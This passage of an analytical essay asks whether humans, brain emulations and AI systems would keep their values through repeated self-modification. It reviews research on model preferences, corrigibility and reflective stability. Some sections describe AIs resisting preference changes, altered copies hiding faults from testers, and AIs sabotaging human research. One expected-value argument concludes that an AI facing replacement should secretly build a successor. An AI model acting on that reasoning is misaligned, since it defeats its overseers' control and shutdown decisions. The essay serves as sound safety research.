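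Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others. More capable models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument about goal preservation.

Researchers disagree about whether these are values in any important sense. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural values shifted a great deal with minor details, such as the format of the question. A forced-choice survey can also produce a ranking where the model has no settled opinion. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each question with the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. This check doesn't show that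 the ranking affects what a model does when writing code or booking a flight.

People's judgements also depend on wording and order, yet few would conclude that people have no values. The evidence for lasting human values comes mostly from studies that follow the same people for years. Nobody has comparable evidence for language models, which their makers usually replace within a year or two.

In an older study, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) used preference cycles to look for signs of reflective instability. They worried that becoming more competent could lead an agent to abandon rules it had never examined. An agent that is good at long projects has to notice when a plan isn't working and reconsider it. Suppose an agent developing a drug asks a person for permission at every stage, but only because it has never examined why it does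 so. If examining the rule would lead the agent to drop it, the agent may suddenly stop asking as it gets better at reconsidering its plans.

Researchers had two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and looked for cycles in their choices. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When asked whether it wanted to remove its cycles, GPT-4 always said yes.

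That fits Omohundro's expectation that capable agents will remove inconsistencies from their preferences. However, cards in a game are only a means to winning, so a cycle in preferences among them is a mistake that any good player would correct. Agreeing to remove it is very different from agreeing to give up a moral commitment. Lucassen and colleagues were also unsure what the trend implied, since more capable models might be approaching stable preferences that still let people correct them, or they might be moving toward resisting correction. Researchers have since seen models try to keep their preferences through retraining.

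### Reflection in a trained AI

The experiments so far involve small changes or shallow reflection. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues that things will get worse when a trained AI can examine its preferences seriously and act on its conclusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever AI would judge its goals by the preferences it already has, so it wouldn't correct them merely because it noticed that its makers had intended different ones. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people who understand this would usually still rather love a few children than spend their lives donating sperm or eggs.

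An AI has a reason to correct bad predictions, whatever its goals are, but no similar pressure pushes those goals towards human ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that reflection magnifies small differences. Suppose training gives an AI an impulse to explore unfamiliar things. A person with this impulse usually likes being curious and would be sorry to lose it. The AI might have the impulse without liking it, and see it as a crude substitute for calculating which information is worth having. Once it could do that calculation, it would remove the impulse. Two AIs with almost equal curiosity could end up very different, depending on how each felt about being curious. Kindness might disappear in the same way. Each decision also changes the standard for the next, so the order of decisions can matter, as it did for Maria, whose values depended on which relative asked first.

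The weakest step in the argument is the claim that differences grow. If an AI's values differ from its makers' by 1 per cent, on some scale, and each round of reflection multiplies the difference by 1.5, it reaches about 58 per cent after ten rounds. If each round instead halves the difference, it falls to about a thousandth of 1 per cent. Either could happen to an AI that judges changes by its present preferences, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect growth.

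Christiano gave a reason to expect the second in *Corrigibility* (2017). He argued that an AI that wants its makers to stay in control, and to be able to correct it, will help them find and fix its remaining faults. Its current preferences would still guide its future ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but towards what its makers intended. Its values wouldn't have to be perfect at the start, only close enough for its corrections to go in the right direction.

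This seems the best reply, but it holds only if the wish to be corrected survives reflection. An AI might come to see that wish as a blunt impulse too, one that was useful when it was less capable but is no longer needed. Nobody knows how close a trained AI would have to start, or whether current training gets it that close.

Stroganov's results bear on the dispute a little. All six models included curiosity among their stated values in most runs, and Claude Sonnet kept it even when limited to eight words. This is some evidence against the view that models regard curiosity as a disposable tool. The final prompts from different runs of the same model were similar but not identical, and they resembled each other more than they resembled those of other models. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of value words, the average overlap was 0.59 within a model and 0.48 between models. But these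 models were editing text that described them, in words learned from people who praise curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction concerns an AI that could remove an impulse from its weights, which none of these models could do.

### Who chooses the successor

Companies currently decide which model replaces another. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all describe systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with people checking the results. Very few systems generate, approve and install their own changes without human review, and fewer also rewrite the standard they use to judge those changes.

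AI nevertheless does a growing share of the work. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. The figure is the company's own, and lines of code are a poor measure of influence. Chen and colleagues recount that, according to the essay, deciding which research problems matter was still a bottleneck, so people still set the direction.

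In the original argument, a single mind changes itself and has to live with the result. Here, a company judges a new model by the company's goals and can reject it without being changed itself. The old model's values survive only if somebody at the company wants them to. That protects people from a model that would pass on bad values, but the protection weakens as models take over the judging. If Claude writes the tests for the next Claude, or reports which of the new model's answers are acceptable, the old model's values start to affect the choice of the new one, even though a person still approves it.

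## The first self-modification

Someone who wants to alter her own mind safely needs to understand it far better than anyone does now. Greater intelligence would help, but she has to make the first change with the mind she already has. Every later version of her will inherit the mistakes she makes then, even versions intelligent enough to have avoided them.

How serious this is depends partly on how fast she learns. Suppose her first change has a 20 per cent chance of ruining her because she knows so little, and she learns enough from each success to halve the risk of the next change. Her total chance of ruin never exceeds about 35 per cent, however many changes she makes, and more than half of it comes from the first change.

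Each change to a brain, however, may also reduce its tolerance for the next. Suppose this second risk starts at 1 per cent and doubles with each change.

| Change | Risk from ignorance | Risk from earlier disturbance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| Second | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Third | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 8% | 10.5% |
| Fifth | about 1% | 16% | about 17% |
| Sixth | under 1% | 32% | about 33% |

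With these invented numbers, the third change is the safest, and the sixth is more dangerous than the first. Yudkowsky described both trends in 2009. He imagined people hoping to become clever enough to get better at changing themselves before their altered brains became too fragile to change again. They could succeed only if their growing skill also let them repair the disturbance from earlier changes. So the first change to a brain is not necessarily the riskiest, because the danger lasts until skill catches up.

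A designed reasoner would get its initial skill from its makers, who would have to understand that skill before switching the reasoner on. The makers would still have to acquire the skill themselves, but they could practise on small programs and throw away their failures.

A mind without such makers could begin with changes that need little skill. One reader of Salib's paper said that if he were an upload, he would happily accept faster processors and more memory, then attach a calculator or a search engine without changing his core thinking. Those additions might make him clever enough to check deeper changes. Another reader joked that the driver for his new virtual cerebellum would be incompatible and leave him frozen. A third replied that whoever had installed it would put the old one back.

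This plan is sensible and resembles the one Yudkowsky sketched in 1999, but it works only if the early additions help answer the later questions. A calculator in the woman's head, for example, would not help her find out which of her dials affects her love for her children.

### Practising on a copy

An emulation could also test a change on a copy of itself. It would run the altered copy beside an unaltered one in the same surroundings, and go back to the saved original if the altered copy failed.

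In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson pointed out that experimenters could rerun trials on an emulation from the same starting point. Drug trials cannot do this, because one person cannot take both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Hanson feared that somebody would combine such reruns with crude methods, such as the equivalent of mind-altering drugs or even torture, to produce emulations with convenient values.

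The procedure is least reliable for a beginner, because few of the changes she proposes are safe. Suppose she proposes 1,000 changes, of which only 10 are safe, and her test passes every safe change and 5 per cent of the harmful ones. About 60 changes pass, and only one in six of those is safe. If she were an expert and half of her 1,000 proposals were safe, the same test would pass about 525, and 95 per cent of those would be safe.

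Some faults also appear late. Yudkowsky warned that certain kinds of madness might incubate for a while before anyone could see them, and the compulsions that dopamine agonists cause can take years to develop. Emulations could reveal such faults sooner because they can run fast. Hanson's example is an emulation that runs about 260 times as fast as a person. At that speed, ten years of testing take two weeks.

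The altered copy would have to spend those ten years among other fast emulations, because a three-second remark from an ordinary person would seem to it to last 13 minutes. The tester would therefore learn little about how it treats ordinary people. Hanson also thought that emulations might go crazy in some unknown way, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If an altered copy broke down late in a very long test, the tester would need the unaltered copy to tell whether the change was the cause.

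An altered copy can also hide its faults. It remembers everything the original knew, including how she planned to test it. If its goals have changed and it wants to keep the new ones, it has a reason to give the answers she would have given. She could ask a friend to design the test and keep it secret from her until after the copying, but this wouldn't help much if the change had made the copy cleverer than the friend.

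A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay about enhancing people with brain implants, replied with advice on how to do this well. He would keep an earlier version of the person with the power to undo changes, and have every altered version try to stay honest with that evaluator. He would also replace small parts one at a time, because he found the idea of improving oneself by building a new mind from scratch extremely frightening. This is good advice if the person stays honest, but if the change affects her honesty, the evaluator loses his best source of information for deciding whether to undo it.

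Rejecting an altered copy also raises a moral problem, because the copy is a person, or at least thinks like one, and stopping it may amount to killing it. Yudkowsky wrote of people being murdered or suspended to disk after an unsuccessful change. A tester who is reluctant to stop a copy has a motive to overlook small faults. Hanson expected that some emulations would care no more about the end of a short-lived copy than about forgetting a party where they had drunk too much, and that this attitude would spread because it was advantageous. The people most likely to use the procedure freely are therefore not typical.

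### Who judges the fiftieth version

Even with perfect tests, the result of a long series of modifications depends on which version judges the others. Suppose each new version chooses differently from its predecessor in 1 per cent of situations, and the judge rejects any version that chooses differently from the standard in more than 2 per cent. The standard may be that predecessor or the original person.

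| Version | Difference from predecessor | Agreement with original | If the predecessor is the standard | If the original is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | accepted | accepted |
| 2 | 1% | 98.01% | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | 1% | 97.03% | accepted | rejected |
| 10 | 1% | 90.4% | accepted | never made |
| 50 | 1% | 60.5% | accepted | never made |

When each version judges the next, all fifty pass without any judge making an error or breaking the rule, but the last agrees with the original only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50). When the original does the judging, she rejects the third version because it differs from her by 2.97 per cent.

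The calculation assumes that later changes never reverse earlier ones. If every situation allows only two choices and each change flips a random 1 per cent of them, some choices will flip back, and about 68 per cent will match the originals after fifty changes. This is higher than the original estimate, but few people would say they had kept their values if so many of their choices were different.

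An emulation is well placed to use the original as its standard. It can keep her switched off and wake a fresh copy for each decision, so that she doesn't change in the meantime. It can also ask both versions the same questions in the same order, which removes the order effects that influenced the philosophers' answers to trolley problems. But it needs to ask many questions, because a short test can easily miss a difference of 1 per cent.

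The drawback is that the original will also reject changes she would later have been glad of. She may raise her limit from 2 to 10 per cent, which would allow ten changes of this size. That is still a small total, so she should choose the changes that improve her most relative to how much they disturb her values. She also stays the same while the versions she judges become harder for her to understand. By the tenth, she may be unable to tell a moral discovery from a moral fault, and a clever enough version might persuade her to accept either.

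The reader who replied to *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggested a compromise in which a very old version advises a more recent one, which can undo changes. He also thought that some version must be able to rewrite these rules, because otherwise they would become an empty formality. He is probably right, but any version that can rewrite the rules can also loosen them, and it will use its own slightly altered values to decide whether to do so.

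Another option is to leave the judging to people who are not changing. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) proposed what he called a cautious intelligence explosion. The makers would give the first AI systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them, and only then decide whether to go on. The next generation would begin with the same aversion, so the makers could stop after any generation. Chalmers said this was very far from foolproof. As an example of how values might be lost, he described a crisis in which somebody has to create a powerful successor at once to save the world and has no time to get its values right. Any procedure that relies on waiting is vulnerable to such a crisis.

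### Enhancing people a little

In 2009 Yudkowsky described human enhancement without outside help as a desperate race against madness. He and Nate Soares now recommend research on making people more intelligent, and they argue for it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could in principle solve the problem of building a safe superintelligence, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such overconfidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence to be fatal. They therefore want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, who might catch themselves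 rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

Yudkowsky had always said that he favoured enhancing people, and the two proposals are quite different, so his position has changed less than it first appears.

| | The race described in 2009 | The proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | a mind far beyond any human | a researcher somewhat beyond the best |
| Who makes the changes | the person being changed | biologists and doctors |
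| Number of changes | many, each made by the last version | few |
| Time available | as little as possible, because of rivals | years or decades, after a halt to AI development |
| Who builds the superintelligence | the person becomes one | the enhanced researchers design one |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first difference to answer the worry about sanity. They write that enhanced researchers would not have to grow into something millions of times larger while keeping their minds intact. In 2009 Yudkowsky had objected to people wanting to be a hundred times as smart. He argued that a change of that size in one step would replace the person with someone else. A modest enhancement avoids that objection because the change is much smaller.

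But a small change can still be unsafe, as Yudkowsky meant to show with his examples of psychosis and Williams syndrome. Someone more able than von Neumann would have a brain at least slightly outside the observed range. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and that a large gap in motivation seems unlikely. This is plausible, since brilliant people today mostly care about the same things as their neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no direct evidence about people beyond the observed range, and there can't be any yet.

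The other differences do more to reconcile the two positions. The researchers would not use their altered minds to choose the next alteration, so errors would not build on one another. If biologists made the changes before birth, as the supplement's mention of genetically engineered geniuses suggests, the whole brain would develop together and nobody would be modifying an adult mind. The proposal is therefore mostly a way to avoid the first self-modification. Other people would modestly enhance the researchers to give them the skill needed to design a safe AI.

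It would stop being one if the enhanced researchers decided to enhance themselves further. They would probably be better than anyone else at operating on their own brains, and might feel pressure to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on slow enhancement, visibly altruistic candidates and well-designed institutions to prevent abuses. They concede that people may reasonably fear a seizure of power, and that it is very uncertain whether the biology will work. They also say the plan can't run alongside an AI race, because even enhanced researchers would be too slow to win it.

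### Whether self-knowledge keeps values steady

Some people expect intelligence to make values more stable. According to *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a person can control where her values drift much better than a company can control a future AI, because she can observe her own mind from the inside. Few people try to do this, and fewer still know much about how reward works in the brain. On this view, a person who introspected better and understood more neuroscience would notice a change in her motives early and correct it.

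The essay proposes implants that add artificial layers of processing to the brain. After every few layers, the implant would translate its signals back into ordinary brain activity, so that the person could still notice her own thoughts in the usual way. The candidates would be people with long careers of helping others, whose close friends and relatives speak well of them. Several would go through the process together, to reduce the chance that one would drift in a strange direction alone.

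The essay also argues that many of the traps a self-modifying person might fall into would make her less dangerous. Somebody who spends all day stimulating her own pleasure centres, for instance, won't take over the world. It admits that other traps, such as caring less about people outside her own group, would leave her fully competent. It offers no remedy for traps that nobody can predict.

The essay uses "value stability" to mean a tendency to carry out one decisive act that would make the world safe and leave humanity time to reflect on what it wants. This is narrower than keeping one's values, because a person could fit this meaning and change completely a week later. The narrower meaning makes the claim easier to believe, but much less relevant to a mind that intends to go on changing itself.

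The reader who replied at length thought the candidates' most important quality would be a record of keeping promises when doing so required a large sacrifice and they expected no reward. He considered general kindness a poor substitute, because an enhanced person who is merely kind might decide that the world would contain more happiness if other beings replaced the existing people. Someone who had promised to look after those people would have a reason not to replace them. The essay's writer largely agreed about promises, but knew of no principled way to select people for this quality, and thought that someone who had become superhumanly kind would probably not kill people to make room for others.

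The experiments on moral judgement give this view limited support. Analytical skill helped people notice false ratings, but philosophical training did not protect people from order effects. None of the participants had unusual access to their own brains, so a person with good instruments might do better. Still, if the implant changes her introspection, she can't rely on it alone to find out whether the change went well, and her friends, who are not changing, may notice before she does.

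### Emulations that copy, compete and upgrade

An emulation's first self-modification may happen before it decides to alter anything, because the scan that creates it can be faulty. Hanson expected that most emulations based on brain models that were not quite good enough, such as ones that got the hormonal control of emotion wrong, would go crazy or attempt suicide. He expected the same of an accurate emulation with no connection to the outside world. He thought even crude eyes and fingers might be enough to make life worth living.

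If the scan is accurate, Chalmers expects the emulation to keep the basic values of the person scanned. Less basic values might shift with circumstances. For example, an emulation that values its own survival might come to care more about emulations than about biological people. Human values are imperfect, but people understand the imperfections well, which Chalmers counts as an advantage. He is much less confident about later upgrades, because creating or enhancing a successor can have unforeseen consequences even if every version tries to preserve its values.

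Hanson described a way for values to change even if no emulation ever edits itself. Suppose one emulated lawyer in a thousand is willing to copy herself whenever a copy could earn a bare living, and the other 999 refuse. If she and her copies double every month, they make up about half of all emulated lawyers after ten months and 99.9 per cent after twenty. The profession's values have then changed almost completely even though no lawyer's values have changed, so tests on individual copies would not detect the shift. Hanson thought investors would speed this up by lending money to the candidates with the most convenient values.

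In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley worries instead about the values emulations start with. He thinks they could improve themselves far more easily than biological people can. Uploading Joseph Stalin would produce a Stalin who can copy himself and think faster. Dearnaley points out that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires, and that even a decent person may not stay decent with that much power. He considers uploading more dangerous than AI itself unless a well-behaved superintelligence polices it.

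If Yudkowsky was right about madness, a dictator of the kind Dearnaley fears will probably break down when he upgrades himself. But a high rate of failure protects other people only if almost nobody tries or every attempt fails. If 1,000 emulations rush to upgrade themselves and 99 per cent of them break, ten are left. Those ten were willing to take a 99 per cent risk, and nobody careful can compete with them.

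One of Dearnaley's readers suggested that a desperate humanity could edit and monitor an emulation until it was trustworthy, because neuroscientists know more about brains than anyone knows about an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader accepted that experimenting on an enslaved human mind would be dystopian. Under his proposal, the people with the skill to make the changes would not be changing themselves. The proposal assumes that neuroscientists can find a person's values in a simulated brain, which they currently can't do.

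### AI built like a brain

An AI could also work on the same principles as a brain without copying any particular person's. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of such systems, expects them to have a large part that learns from experience and a smaller, fixed part that issues rewards, as innate drives do in people. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that such an AI would choose a plan because the thought of it is appealing now, rather than simply adding up the reward it expects later. Similarly, a person can turn down an addictive drug even though she knows she would enjoy it.

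This kind of AI would therefore judge changes to itself by its present desires, as the argument requires. But it would have many desires and no utility function to rank them. Suppose it wants to please its user and to tell the truth, and also wishes it cared less about pleasing people. If that wish is just one more thought with some appeal, it won't necessarily override the desire to please. The outcome may depend on which thought comes up first and how the AI describes the choice to itself. The AI could decide differently tomorrow, but if it has access to its own workings, it might permanently delete whichever desire lost today, much as a person with a control panel for their own mind could.

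A designed reasoner's makers would choose its innate rewards, so they could leave out spite or the love of status. But they would also have to put in whatever makes people kind, and nobody knows exactly what that is. An emulation would at least have the kindness of the person it was copied from.

### An AI that declines to improve itself

All these dangers assume the mind goes ahead with the modification. Salib argues that many AIs would not. If a more capable AI is dangerous to people because its goals may differ from theirs, it is dangerous to a less capable AI for the same reason. An AI that understands this and can't make sure its successor will share its goals has good reason not to create one. Salib writes of such systems' "fears", but he notes readers can take the word as a metaphor for how they would act.

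Salib gives two reasons why copying an AI's goal into its successor may fail. The first is that many goals refer to the system that has them. If an AI wants to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will want to maximise its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel.

The second reason is that an AI may not have learned the goal its makers rewarded. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment where chests outnumbered keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips by bending metal may come to value bending for its own sake. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The makers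 would consider this an improvement, but by the first AI's standard the successor wastes metal. The first AI can't copy its preference for bending directly, because that preference is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

Whether an AI would stop therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks they will arrive in that order, because each seems to require most of what the previous one does, and more. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that, if AIs have any influence over it, progress will level off when they reach roughly human ability.

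He also considers the case where AIs find alignment easier than improving themselves, and so improve without pausing. He argues that because people can already improve AI, people in that case should be close to solving alignment too. This reply is clever, but it works only if the same problems are easy for people and for machines.

Competition might force an AI to improve itself anyway, but Salib thinks a handful of AIs could cooperate more easily than people can, for example by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive.

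That last point can also be used against his conclusion. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people will replace it with a model that doesn't care about bending metal. If it survives it can bend 100 tonnes, so waiting yields 10 tonnes on average. Secretly building a successor that can bend the same amount, but has only a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goal, yields 30. The AI should therefore build the successor, even though the successor probably won't share its goal. One of Salib's readers made a similar argument, and said he would create a powerful child with only roughly his values if the alternative was to lose everything he cared about.

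Other readers objected that many improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. It could run on faster hardware, gather better information about the world, or make temporary copies that delete themselves when a task is finished. They thought these changes might take it well past human ability. Salib agreed that such changes are less risky, but expected them to be less powerful too. He also thought that a large increase in speed alone could alter a mind's priorities, since an emulation running very fast would face different problems from the person it came from. This is possible, but many of the changes would be small enough for an AI to test one at a time.

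Another worry is that not all AIs would be equally cautious. One reader argued that an AI with a simple goal could check a successor more easily than one with something like human values, so the worst systems would improve first. Another doubted that a goal's simplicity matters much in practice, and Salib's example of bending and casting somewhat supports this doubt. An AI that is reckless or doesn't notice the danger would certainly go ahead before a careful one, however complicated its goal.

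In May 2024, Salib wrote that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research. Anthropic's figures for its own code suggest that companies have since given models a large share of the work of building their successors. This doesn't refute Salib, because people ordered the work and he was predicting what AIs would do if they could choose. He explicitly set aside systems that people use as tools to improve AI, though he called them a serious danger. His argument therefore leaves out the kind of improvement that is now happening.

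### Which minds the claim fits

If Salib is right about even some AIs, a mind that knows it lacks the necessary skill can decline to take a dangerous first step. The risk then falls mainly on minds that overestimate themselves, don't see the danger, or have more to lose by waiting. For those that go ahead, the danger depends on who has the skill and who judges the result.

| Mind | Who has the skill at the first change | Who can judge the result | How well the claim fits |
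|---|---|---|---|
| An adult who alters her own brain | nobody | mostly her altered self | very well |
| A person whom doctors enhance modestly | doctors, in part | doctors, friends and colleagues | partly, because side effects remain |
| An emulation that upgrades itself in a hurry | nobody | its altered self | very well |
| An emulation with saved copies and plenty of time | nobody at first | the saved original | less well |
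| A trained AI that alters its own weights | nobody yet | its altered self, or people who kept the old weights | well in the first case, less well in the second |
| A designed reasoner | its makers | a checker that uses the original goal | poorly, if anyone can build one |

The claim applies best to a mind that must do everything alone, including judging afterwards whether it has been harmed, as the woman at the control panel must. It applies less well to an emulation that wakes its original before every decision, even though the emulation's brain is just as tangled as hers. Some of the contrast Yudkowsky drew between brains and machines is therefore between minds that alter themselves alone and minds that have help.

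An emulation that judges every change by its saved original may have to stop after two or ten changes, because each one disturbs its values a little. A designed reasoner with a separate, readable goal could replace its planner fifty times without this loss, if its makers had solved the problems that still prevent anyone from building one. A patient emulation might be nearly as safe when making one modest change, but to make fifty it would need a way to alter its abilities without affecting its values, and no one has found a way to do that in a brain.

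## When stability preserves the wrong values

Keeping its values through fifty modifications makes a mind safer only if those values are good. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake-baking AI would keep its goal through any number of upgrades and get better at pursuing it each time. If its makers had meant it to cure diseases, they would wish its goal were less stable.

### What greater intelligence does not correct

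Some faults tend to disappear as a mind becomes more capable. Suppose the paperclip agent misunderstands general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Satellite navigation depends on the theory because clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. The agent's lorries go astray, so it makes fewer paperclips than it expected. This gives it a reason to find the mistake, and it probably will as it becomes more intelligent.

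Suppose an AI's makers wanted it to promote human wellbeing, and it came to want paperclips by accident. As it becomes more intelligent, it will understand exactly what they intended, but its present goal will still give it no reason to change that goal.

Yudkowsky (2016) uses this contrast in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* to introduce the term in his title. It refers to a feature that could take several forms. An agent with any one of these forms will, other things being equal, choose only successors that share that form. Despite the name, such an agent is reflectively stable in that respect, not merely reflectively consistent. Its makers can't rely on it to correct the feature, so they have to choose the right form themselves.

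Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of an agent's method of making decisions and of its prior probabilities, which it holds before seeing any evidence. Suppose a stranger tells an agent that unless it pays him five dollars, he will use magic to torture a billion billion people. If the agent gives his claim a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of victims is a million, so it pays. Most people would say it took the threat far too seriously. But unlike when its lorries get lost, the agent never sees a prediction fail, and it will want its successors to start from the same probabilities. The features that intelligence doesn't correct therefore include some that look more like beliefs than values.

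### Moral change in people

Human values change more readily than the paperclip agent's, and some of the changes look like improvements. Many people once saw nothing wrong with slavery, and their descendants abhor it. If a slaveholder in 1750 had been able to modify his own mind, he might have made his indifference permanent.

Some of this change probably came from changes in factual beliefs. One slaveholder may have believed that the people he enslaved felt little pain, while another knew how much they suffered and didn't care. Better information could have changed how the first man acted, even if his values had stayed the same. The second man had to start caring about something new. The case for instability depends on people like him, and it is hard to say how much of the historical change they account for.

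It is also puzzling how anyone could acquire a new value rationally. In her book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard presents this problem as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she has only worked out what she cared about all along. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did.

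In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) answers that a person can have an inkling of a value before she fully grasps it. One of her examples is a woman who wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. The woman arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a film, and she pinches herself to stay awake. She can't fully explain why the effort is worthwhile, but the person she is trying to become could. Callard holds that this later self sets the standard for judging what the woman does now. Her present desires, not her later self, cause her efforts, but the full justification for them comes only at the end of the process.

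In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard concludes that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying the values one already has. If she is right, an agent that judges every change by its present goals can't change in one of the ways that is rational. For example, the paperclip agent would go to the symphony to learn to value music only if that produced more paperclips.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that such cases need a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors and cleared his mind. With practice, running became easier, and he found new things to like about it, such as a sense of control over his own fatigue. The reasons he already had at each stage were enough to explain why he ran. If he is right, a mind can judge by its present values and still acquire new ones, as long as it starts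 with a variety of desires that can lead to them. The paperclip agent has only one desire, so its values stay the same on either account.

Aspiration offers little support for changing one's values with a control panel. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a patient, who knows that she wants to be cured and can leave the cure to her doctor. An aspirant can't be sure that she wants the new value until she has it, and she finds out by working towards it. A control panel would give her the value without that work, so she would have no chance to change her mind halfway. Katsafanas also observes that Callard's aspirants all have models to follow, such as the people who love music whom the music student can watch. The first mind to give itself an entirely new value would have no such model.

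A sceptic can reply that anyone who calls the end of slavery progress is judging it by values that people acquired through the change. A society that had moved in the opposite direction would call that progress too, just as the reader of Carlsmith's novel believes it opened her eyes. So a long record of generations approving of their own values is no evidence that values improve.

This is correct about the record, but people who want to preserve their values have no neutral standard either, since they too judge by the values they have now. For many people, those values include some doubt about themselves. They think that earlier generations, who were just as confident, were badly wrong about whom to care for, and they suspect that they may be making similar mistakes. Their present values therefore give them a reason not to make all of those values permanent.

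The standard was not entirely new either. Enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, and part of the change was that others began to take their objections seriously. The novel's reader, by contrast, has stopped taking other people into account. A committed egoist would say this difference doesn't matter, and the argument here doesn't prove him wrong. It is meant for people who already care about others and think they may have left someone out.

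Callard's account can't help such people decide which changes to welcome. A recruit to a violent gang may aspire in much the same way as the music student. He may look up to the gang's most ruthless member, force himself through his first beatings, and hope to become someone who no longer has to force himself.

Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that restricting a self-modifying mind to one set of values is unethical, because it denies the mind the self-determination that such minds want most. This assumes that the mind wants self-determination. An emulated person probably would, but an AI that wanted only paperclips would see the freedom to choose other goals as a threat to paperclip production.

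### Limiting the pace of change

Makers could also let a mind's goals change, but only slowly. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at SingularityNET, proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. He doesn't expect unchangeable code to hold back a system of human ability or more, because the system could work around the fixed part or bribe somebody to change it. He also thinks human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for an exact copy to make sense inside a machine.

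One of his metagoals makes the goals settle down. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, let d measure how different two sets of goals are, and let N be a fixed interval. The system tries to ensure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

where c is a number below 1. Each change must therefore be smaller than the one before. If the goals first change by 2 units and c is 0.9, the next change must be under 1.8 units and the one after that under 1.62. However long the system runs, all its changes together can't exceed 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 units.

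Another metagoal lets the goals keep changing but limits their speed:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k

If k is 1 unit, the goals can move 20 units in 20 intervals and 1,000 units in 1,000.

Suppose the makers chose badly, and good values are 30 units away from the system's first goals. The system can never reach them under the settling rule. It could reach them in 30 intervals under the speed limit, but it could just as easily move 30 units further away. Neither rule controls the direction of change. A slow pace is useful mainly because it gives somebody time to notice a bad change and stop it.

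Goertzel supports the settling rule with the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a procedure always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads from every starting point to the same place. Goertzel applies this to the probabilities of the system's possible states, including its goals, and argues that the metagoal makes the system's development behave like such a procedure on average. He presents his proofs only as rough sketches, and this step is doubtful. The metagoal limits how far one system moves from its own earlier goals, but it doesn't bring two different systems closer together. A paperclip-maker and a cheesecake-baker that never changed their goals would stay equally far apart. If the theorem did apply to them, both would end up with the same pattern of goals, which is not what their makers would mean by stability.

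For the speed limit, Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that under certain conditions a procedure leaves at least one point unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will get there. For example, the procedure that turns x into 1 − x leaves 0.5 unchanged, but it turns 0.2 into 0.8 and back forever. Goertzel expects the system to search for modifications that bring it closer to a steady state, perhaps by simulating many versions of itself. Early systems probably wouldn't have enough computing power for this. He suggests that the search would also have a useful side effect, because having to predict its own modifications would give a system a reason to stay simple enough to understand.

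He lists seven ways in which the settling rule could fail. For instance, the system might put too little effort into its metagoal, or later modifications might gradually work around it. A single rare shock might change the goals more than all the ordinary changes combined. The measure d might also miss important differences between goals. "Keep people happy" and "keep people looking happy" differ by one word, but a system pursuing the second might do terrible things.

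In his most flexible version, the system may also revise the measure, within a limit. Suppose each revision makes the same change of goals count as 10 per cent smaller. After 50 revisions, the system could change its goals nearly 200 times as fast as the original measure allowed, without breaking its rule.

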